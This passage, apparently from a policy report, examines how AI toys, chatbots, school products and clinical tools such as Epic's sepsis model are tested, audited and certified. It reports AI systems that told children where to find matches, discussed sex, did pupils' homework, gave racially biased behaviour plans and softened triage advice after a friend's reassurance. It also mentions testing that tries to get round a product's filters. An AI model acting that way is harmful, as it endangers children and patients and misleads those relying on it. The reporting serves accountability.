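Common Sense Media's income includes donations, grants and fees from companies that license its ratings. In January 2024, it announced a partnership with OpenAI on AI guidelines for families. In January 2026, the two merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's AI safety, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the measure. The October rating suggests that these ties did not make Common Sense Media lenient. Its campaign for stricter laws could instead bias it toward harsh ratings, since alarming results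 strengthen the case for those laws.

### AI toys

Talking toys can reach children too young to have a ChatGPT account. PIRG, a US consumer group, tested several for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published that November. It asked the toys where to find dangerous objects, held longer conversations with them about unsuitable subjects, and examined their privacy and parental controls. Curio's toy Grok mostly refused to answer the questions about dangerous objects. The Miko 3 robot, set up for a five-year-old, told testers where to find matches and plastic bags. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which used GPT-4o, explained how to light a match and discussed sexual practices in detail.

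OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the company had broken OpenAI's policies. FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear and announced an "internal safety audit", which was a self-review. About a week later it put the bear back on sale, saying that it had tested and strengthened the safeguards. PIRG's test had an effect within days, but parents had to rely on the company's claim that the repair had worked. In December PIRG reported that another toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, had also discussed sexual practices with testers.

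PIRG tested too few toys to estimate how common such failures are. Its results may also soon be out of date, because the AI model usually runs on a company's servers and the maker can replace it after a family buys the toy.

### Adam's Law

California will soon require some makers to have their products audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. The law covers companion chatbots, which California defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), phases in the main duties.

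| Date | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| From 1 July 2027 | Assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot; introduce safeguards and publish a child safety policy |
| By 1 January 2028 | Test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, then repeat this every two years |
| By 1 January 2029, or before a later first release | Have the first independent child safety audit, then another every two years |
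| From 1 January 2032 | Have audits even if annual revenue is under $500 million |

The company does the risk assessment itself but must include certain information. It must summarise the results of any evaluations it did for physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must also describe its methods, cite the public tests and research it consulted, and name any child-safety experts who helped it develop new methods. If it used only public tests, it must justify that choice. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

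The law sets no maximum failure rate, and the company doesn't have to publish the assessment. The duty to summarise "any evaluation" should discourage selective reporting, but a company can still hide a bad result among several good ones in a short summary.

If a product is open to children, the law also requires the chatbot to refer a child who is at risk of suicide to a crisis service. By default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. If a child is in imminent danger, the company must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline, so it could comply without sending the kind of alert that Common Sense Media's testers were waiting for.

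An auditor will examine whether the company has set up and followed policies that meet these requirements. The company must provide all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking. The auditor must describe the safeguards, how the company tested them, any material breaches of the law, and how well the company's internal controls work. The law doesn't explicitly require auditors to run their own tests, so an auditor who only read documents might approve an alert system that doesn't work.

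The two-year interval between audits is long for a chatbot that may change every month. A company must have an extra audit before releasing a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the company an incentive to conclude that the risk has not increased.

The lead auditor may never have to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. If AB 1405 has become law and takes effect by 1 January 2027, the version without the perjury rule applies. Otherwise, the lead auditor must sign under penalty of perjury, and the report must list the audit team, its methods and any conflicts of interest. That version also bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and bars the company from tying payment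 to the result. The company would still choose and pay its auditor. A perjury rule could deter auditors from lying, but it would do little to prevent carelessness or lenient judgment.

Under either version, parents will mostly depend on the company's own account of its audit, because most of what the auditor writes will not be public. The company must send a summary to California's attorney general within 30 business days and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, and the company can redact trade secrets and private information. Any report the attorney general receives is confidential, but prosecutors can use it to enforce the law.

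Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. If certain violations cause a child actual harm, the child and the child's parents can also sue.

The revenue limit will probably exempt small toy makers from the audits until 2032, even if their toys count as companion chatbots. They would still have to assess the risks and let outsiders report incidents to them, but those reports may not achieve much if nobody answers them. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form for European users.

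### Who wanted audits

OpenAI has supported audits in principle. The ballot measure it proposed with Common Sense Media would have required independent child-safety audits, with reports to the attorney general. Child-safety groups generally want outside oversight because they don't trust companies to put safety first. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, argued after the GPT-5 test that without oversight, AI companies would keep trading safety for engagement.

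Technology trade groups, including TechNet, opposed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. They argued that it would hold back innovation and deny children useful tools. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Adam's Law avoids this objection by letting children use the chatbots with safeguards.

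Legislators also weakened Adam's Law before passing it. Earlier drafts, whose summaries CalMatters (2026) has collected, would have let families seek punitive damages. They would also have sent every full audit report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on the audits from 2028. That report would have been particularly useful to parents because it could have compared products without relying on each company's summary of its own audit.

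## AI products in schools

A school can question a vendor before signing a contract, which a parent downloading an app can't do, but most of what the school learns comes from the vendor. The vendor answers the school's questionnaire, promises to protect pupils' data, and lists any seals the product has earned. It may also offer a study, often one it paid for, in which pupils who used the product did well.

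Schools use this material to judge three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What vendors usually offer | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The product protects pupils' data | A privacy policy or pledge | Records of where the data goes, and a search for data the vendor should have deleted |
| It behaves safely | Questionnaire answers, a seal | Conversations with the version pupils will use, including attempts to get round its filters |
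| It helps pupils learn | Usage figures, teachers' praise, a study | A randomised comparison, ending with a test that pupils take without the product |

Good evidence for one claim is little help in judging the others. For example, an AI tutor could store every record securely and still do pupils' homework for them.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), last updated on 19 January, sets out standards for AI products in England's schools and colleges. For example, a tutoring chatbot should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also avoid phrases such as "I think", enforce time limits that pupils can't bypass, and alert the school's safeguarding lead if a pupil seems to be in distress.

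A school can check some of this in an afternoon. For example, a teacher could log in as a pupil, type a message about self-harm and see whether the safeguarding lead gets an alert. When Common Sense Media's testers tried something similar with ChatGPT for Teens, they triggered no alerts to parents.

Other standards are too vague to test. Products must "effectively and reliably" keep pupils from harmful content, but the department sets no maximum failure rate. If 1,000 pupils each send 20 messages a week and one message in 10,000 gets a harmful answer, the school can expect about two harmful answers a week. A head teacher might reasonably disagree with a vendor who called that reliable.

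The department expects suppliers to provide evidence that they meet the standards, but it doesn't name anyone to check that evidence. Suppliers can therefore declare that their own products comply. Teachmate (2026), whose AI platform serves teachers at 2,300 schools, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards, so they presumably understand them well, but this also means the company assessed itself against criteria it had helped to shape.

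Schools' advice on questioning vendors can come from a vendor. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* gives schools a question for each of 13 standards, with examples of strong and weak answers. The questions are useful, but the company illustrates them with its own AI maths tutor, Skye.

The government now plans to certify products. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot found that schools struggled to work out which products would meet their needs. The department has since opened a consultation. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and might legally require companies to take part if too few joined. A government department has less reason than a commercial certifier to please vendors. But the certificate will be worth much more if the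 department's staff test products than if they only read suppliers' documents.

They will also need to agree on what the standards mean. In September 2026 the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited people to send in imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or fall in between. The examples should help the public respond to the consultation. A certifier will need precise rules for borderline cases, or two assessors could reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

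UK schools already have some experience with a narrower scheme, in which the UK Safer Internet Centre accredits school web filters by assessing their providers against set standards. In *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, Powell warns that this accreditation is "not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test what they use. The accreditation also doesn't cover monitoring software, which alerts staff to worrying behaviour, so a school could buy an accredited filter and still miss a pupil in danger.

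### Digital Promise's seal

In the United States, the non-profit Digital Promise offers a certification called Responsibly Designed AI. Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025) describes how 39 school leaders, technology specialists, school staff and researchers helped design the certification. Officials in districts including Chicago and Denver were preparing to use it when buying products.

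Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* lists five requirements for vendors. A vendor must publish a privacy policy, publish a security policy with a plan for data breaches, document its efforts to reduce bias, label AI-generated content that users might take for a person's work, and let users override at least one of the AI's decisions or recommendations. Digital Promise's staff assess evidence that the vendor submits, and the requirements don't include a test of the product by Digital Promise.

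This is still better than a vendor's own declaration, because an outsider can reject a weak application. Asking for two examples of bias that the company found and fixed is particularly sensible, since a company that never looked for bias would struggle to produce them. But a company could find and fix two small problems and miss a serious one. The rule on overrides is also easy to satisfy, because a product that makes 20 kinds of recommendation could pass by letting teachers override only one.

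The seal therefore gives a school some assurance about a company's data policies but little about its data practices, because a company can publish a good policy and break it. It gives almost no assurance about what a chatbot tells a distressed pupil. It also lasts for two years, no matter how often the product changes.

These weaknesses appear to be common. The EDDS Institute told the UK Parliament that certification schemes and procurement rules for school technology rely heavily on vendors' documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave. The institute sells audits of such products and would gain from stricter rules, but its description fits the Digital Promise seal.

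### Studies that developers pay for

England has a separate scheme for claims about learning. The EdTech Evidence Board, which the Department for Education funds, asks vendors for a portfolio of evidence. Under the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evaluation Board Criteria 2026* (2026), trained reviewers judge each portfolio on six core criteria, such as whether research informs the product's development. A board of seven then ratifies the results, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*. The reviewers can spot a badly designed study that a busy head teacher would miss, but they can't make up for a lack of good studies, and the vendor chooses which studies to include.

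Vendors' studies of their own products tend to be favourable. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared the effect sizes found in evaluations of school programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of pupils who used a programme and pupils who didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which puts results from different tests on one scale. The average effect size was substantially larger when the developer had carried out or commissioned the study than when an independent party had.

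The abstract of *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (Best Evidence Encyclopedia, 2021) reports evidence against the explanation that developers simply had better programmes to evaluate. A developer can get a larger effect without dishonesty, for instance by giving schools more help during the study than ordinary customers receive, or by not publishing a disappointing result.

The choice of test also affects the results. If a reading programme teaches 50 words and the test covers those 50, its pupils will do well whether or not they read better. A later review of the same database, which EdCentral summarises, covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. Effects were larger on average when people with a possible stake in the programme had written the test. All the studies were randomised or quasi-experimental, so comparing similar groups doesn't remove the problem.

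This difference could change a school's decision. An effect of 0.30 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, while an effect of 0.15 would move them only to the 56th. If a vendor's study reports 0.30 and an independent study would have found 0.15, the school may pay for twice the benefit it gets. These reviews cover school programmes in general, so they don't show how large the bias is for AI tutors. But AI vendors have the same incentive, so schools should ask who paid for a study, who wrote the test, and whether the vendor ran other studies.

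### The experiment with GPT-4 tutors

Even an honest vendor can measure the wrong thing. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up. Nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. Pupils then took a test without AI.

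KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results compared with pupils who had no AI:

| Tutor | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks out of 100 on the test, a score 17% lower would be about 50. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and so did worse when they had to work alone.

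A vendor selling GPT Tutor could truthfully advertise that pupils solved more than twice as many problems with it. A school might take that as proof of learning, but when tested without AI, these pupils did no better than those who had practised without it. Only the unaided test showed this, and a vendor that collects data automatically from its own product won't have results from such a test.

The results support England's rule that tutors shouldn't give full answers by default, because GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm that GPT Base caused. They don't show that hints improve learning. The experiment covered one subject at one school over a few sessions, using a model that companies have long since replaced. Newer tutors may teach better, but a school needs a comparable test of them to know.

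Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong propose that certification should require up-to-date, peer-reviewed evidence of educational benefits from independent experts with no conflict of interest. This would deal with the developer effect, but it may be too slow for AI, since the GPT-4 experiment took place in 2023 and appeared in a journal only in 2025. A more practical rule might require a quick independent trial of each major version, with peer review only of the trial method. The Education Endowment Foundation and the Department for Education launched a testbed in May 2026 to produce more evidence on which products schools should buy.

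Existing research doesn't yet help schools much. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* reports on an analysis of 56 research reviews, only four of which specifically included children with special educational needs. Head teachers would find little evidence in them on whether a product helps the pupils who struggle most.

### Bias in teacher assistants

AI teacher assistants write lesson plans, worksheets and other documents for staff. Common Sense Media tested Google's Gemini assistant for Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated the category a "Moderate Risk" overall. It found that these tools could help teachers but sometimes produced stereotypes or presented misinformation as fact.

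It also asked the Google and MagicSchool tools for plans for managing pupils' bad behaviour. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the tools recommended more punitive measures for fictional pupils with names common among Black Americans, and more supportive ones for pupils they seemed to classify as white. A teacher who requests a plan for one pupil has no other plan to compare it with, and Education Week (2025) notes that teachers can easily miss such differences.

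To detect whether a tool treats one group of pupils more harshly, a tester has to compare many plans for pupils who differ only in name. If the tool recommended harsh measures in 30% of plans for one group and 50% for the other, the tester would need roughly 90 plans per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Teachers don't generate that many plans to compare, but a vendor or a large district could do so in a day and have staff grade them without seeing the names.

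Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the companies said they could not reproduce the findings. They may be right about the versions they tried, because these tools give different answers each time and companies update them often. An independent auditor could settle the dispute by running the original prompts many times on the version that Common Sense Media used, if the companies kept a copy. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans or support plans for disabled pupils. This advice is reasonable because a biased plan could affect a child for years and the time saved is small.

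### The collapse of AllHere

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district unveiled Ed, a chatbot for pupils and their families. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, predicted that it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before". Education Week (2024) reports that the district had hired AllHere, a start-up, to build it for up to $6 million over five years. Within months AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had left. Fortune (2026) reports that the district had paid $3 million by the time it stopped working with the company, about three months after the launch.

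AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September. Federal prosecutors then charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (Los Angeles Times, *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud*, 2024). They allege that she defrauded investors of nearly $10 million, according to LA School Report, but the charges have not been proven in court.

A whistleblower had also complained about how AllHere handled pupils' data. In *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, Butcher and Smith (2026) cite the affair as evidence that school officials need help with AI. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have checked the complaint by tracing where the chatbot sent the data, which a privacy questionnaire can't establish.

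How the district chose AllHere is still disputed. Carvalho has said he had no role in the selection and that the company won through bidding required by law. LA School Report describes a meeting invitation that suggests district administrators were consulting AllHere five months before the contract vote, though nobody has confirmed that the meeting took place. Carvalho resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation that media reports have linked to the contract.

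A seal would probably not have warned the district that AllHere might run out of money, because neither Digital Promise's requirements nor England's standards cover a vendor's finances. The district could have asked for audited accounts, but if the prosecutors are right, AllHere's investors were misled too, so the district would also have needed to confirm the company's sales with other customers. It could also have limited its losses by paying in stages, with each payment due only after Ed had passed a test with real pupils.

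## AI products in health care

A hospital can check a vendor's claims better than most schools can, because it can run a prediction tool on past patients' records and compare the predictions with what later happened to those patients. Yet hundreds of US hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before any outsider had published such a comparison.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the model's area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83.

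The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates two groups, such as patients who develop sepsis and those who don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from the first group has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the second. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and got an AUC of 0.63. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Their figures give these totals for 38,455 hospital stays:

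| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it identified. Those 183 were about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

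### Why the figures differed

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and treated the illness as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

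The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, so the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already knew. A later Michigan study measured this effect in the same model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model was 87% accurate when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 87% figure even though the model was only slightly better than chance at giving hospitals an early warning.

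Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers on the 2021 study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions. An auditor could therefore have found the problem only with criteria that defined sepsis and excluded predictions made too late to help.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold without the tuning hospitals do before switching the model on. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's view that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. This doesn't answer the main criticism, because the AUC covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of cases. Epic also pointed out that the model might have helped the 183 patients whom clinicians had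 not treated in time. Hospitals have to weigh that benefit against thousands of false alarms that take staff away from other patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason for the update. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

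*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of Epic's sepsis prediction model at four US health systems, using data from 227,091 hospital visits. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figures for the new version, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study's results supported the company's claim. But Epic employees gave the researchers those figures in a video meeting, and other hospitals and patients can't look them up. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

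### An error rate of one in 100,000

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, has used an ordinary consumer protection law to challenge another company's figures. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. In September 2024, Paxton's office announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* that an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate". At least four large Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data.

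To support a rate this low with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough to draw such a sample from. Its customers needed to know how many of these summaries somebody had checked, and how.

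They also needed to know the rate's denominator. If Pieces counted errors per summary, a hospital could expect at most one severe error in 100,000 summaries. If it counted errors per statement, the same rate would allow one in every 5,000 summaries, assuming 20 statements per summary.

Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the settlement clause that requires Pieces either to disclose what each advertised metric means and how the company calculates it, or to hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. It paid no penalty, and the agreement ends after five years.

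Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. That is a fair point, since two careful companies could disagree about which errors are severe, but it gives a company that invents its own measure more reason to explain it. Paxton's announcement included no corrected rate, so hospitals still couldn't tell how often the software made serious mistakes. The settlement also lets Pieces choose between disclosure and an audit. If it chooses disclosure, even a clear definition would leave hospitals relying on the company's own count.

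### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

Consumers have even less information than hospitals for judging AI products. OpenAI tests its models' health answers with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations that it published in 2025. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for a good answer, and a language model grades the answers against them. The doctors' involvement makes the criteria more credible, and outsiders can run the test. But the overall score is an average over many kinds of question, so a model can do well on it while giving dangerous advice in a few emergencies. A separate score for emergencies would reveal this only if the test includes the kinds of emergency that the model gets wrong.

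OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it judged the urgency of a patient's condition. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as laboratory results as well. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 prompts. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency for each case, and half of the cases had a single correct level:

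| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

News reports concentrated on the last row, because ChatGPT Health had advised patients to wait in 52% of emergencies. However, the four emergency cases covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The chatbot underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It made no such mistakes in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including those in the main result would have lowered the rate to 17%. The test revealed a serious weakness on one kind of asthma attack, but two conditions are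 far too few to estimate how often the chatbot fails in emergencies generally.

Other people's opinions also affected the advice. In borderline cases, a comment such as a friend's reassurance that the symptoms were nothing serious increased how often the advice changed, from 3% to 13% of responses. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care. The suicide helpline banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

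OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But its launch announcement, as quoted by Ramaswamy and colleagues, included advice on how urgently to see a clinician among the product's purposes. Despite the disclaimer, a person with chest pain is likely to ask the chatbot whether to go to hospital.

### How the answer format changed the results

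Ramaswamy and colleagues told the chatbot to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. They also published their prompts, so others could test whether those instructions mattered. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. For the four emergency cases, the share of ratings that were not urgent enough varied greatly:

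| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted the free-text answers into letters. Every answer they rated too low got a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of those answers advised the patient to get help the same day, which the scale had no letter for, and to go straight to the emergency department if a blood test was bad or the symptoms got worse. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

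Requiring a model to choose a lettered answer could also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

These results are a good reason not to treat 52% as the chatbot's real failure rate. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get the product in their region and tested other models. With the original prompt, those models sent the patient with asthma symptoms and no test results to the emergency department only 4 times out of 12. Even that may not be a clear failure, because doctors disagreed about the case. The three doctors in the original study classed it as an emergency, but a doctor who reviewed some of the models' answers thought same-day care was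 appropriate for this patient, who could still speak in full sentences. A fairer test would let the chatbot ask questions and give it scripted replies, but someone would still have to decide what the right advice was.

Later tests of other chatbots have had better results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of breathing problems in 7 of 150 responses (4.7%), compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, it did so in 4 of 50 (95% confidence interval about 2% to 19%). The study did not retest ChatGPT Health and used different questions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Users also can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026),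 the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they underestimated.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that the original team would test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. The January version ran on GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the earlier results may no longer apply to the current product.

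### Who checks health AI

In the United States, the answer depends largely on what a product is for and who uses it.

| Product or activity | Who checks it | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical device, such as software that finds tumours on scans | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The maker's evidence for a stated medical use |
| Prediction tool supplied with certified health-record software | Mostly the vendor and the hospital | The vendor must disclose how it built and tested the tool |
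| A hospital's use of AI | An accrediting body, if the hospital chooses | Policies, training and monitoring |
| General chatbot that answers health questions | Usually only its maker before release | Whatever the maker decides to test |

The FDA can examine evidence that the public never sees, but most AI devices reach the market through a procedure in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often doesn't require a new trial with patients. The FDA then publishes a summary, which can leave out a lot. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public information on 130 AI devices and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, which use existing records, and that the summaries of 93 didn't report a test at more than one site. Some makers may have done such tests, but a hospital deciding whether to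 buy the device can't tell from the summary.

The FDA never reviews many of these products. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. Whether the FDA reviews other software depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose, so a company has a legal incentive to describe its chatbot as a source of information rather than a diagnostic tool. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that nobody is required to report to a central body when faulty AI keeps a patient from getting appropriate care. Without such reports, hospitals can't easily learn from each other's mistakes.

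Since the beginning of 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to provide a "model card" for any AI prediction tool they supply with it. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* explains that the card should let health care organisations see how the developer built, trained and validated the tool. Hospitals could have learned from a card for Epic's first sepsis model that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes. But the card would still have been Epic's own account, and no outsider would have confirmed the results.

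In December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, proposed dropping this requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would "fully remove" the model cards, according to the office's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The public could comment until 27 February 2026. Developers must keep providing the cards unless a final rule removes the requirement. The cards are more useful to the staff who choose and test a hospital's software than to doctors, who may rarely read them at the bedside, as the office suggests. Without the requirement, those staff would have to negotiate for the same information in each contract.

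Voluntary schemes mostly examine organisations. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has designed a model card. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, recommending that hospitals monitor AI tools, assess them for bias and report safety problems confidentially. The Joint Commission planned to offer a voluntary certification based on it. URAC, another accreditor, introduced a health AI accreditation in 2025 for both developers and users. Such schemes can lead hospitals to appoint someone to oversee their AI tools, which many may not have done. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, an accredited hospital can follow every procedure and still use a tool that misses too many patients.

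### Why hospitals have to test for themselves

A careful test at one hospital may not predict how a product will perform at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the four health systems, which had all already tuned Epic's second model to their own patients, at whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
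|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Michigan would have missed many more patients at MetroHealth's threshold of 35 than it did at its own threshold of 14, and MetroHealth would have had many more false alarms at 14.

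The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a routine blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores at that stage. A warning might have come too late for many of them anyway. But a hospital has to include these patients to estimate what share of all its sepsis cases the model will detect. At Michigan, including them lowers the figure from 60% to about 42%.

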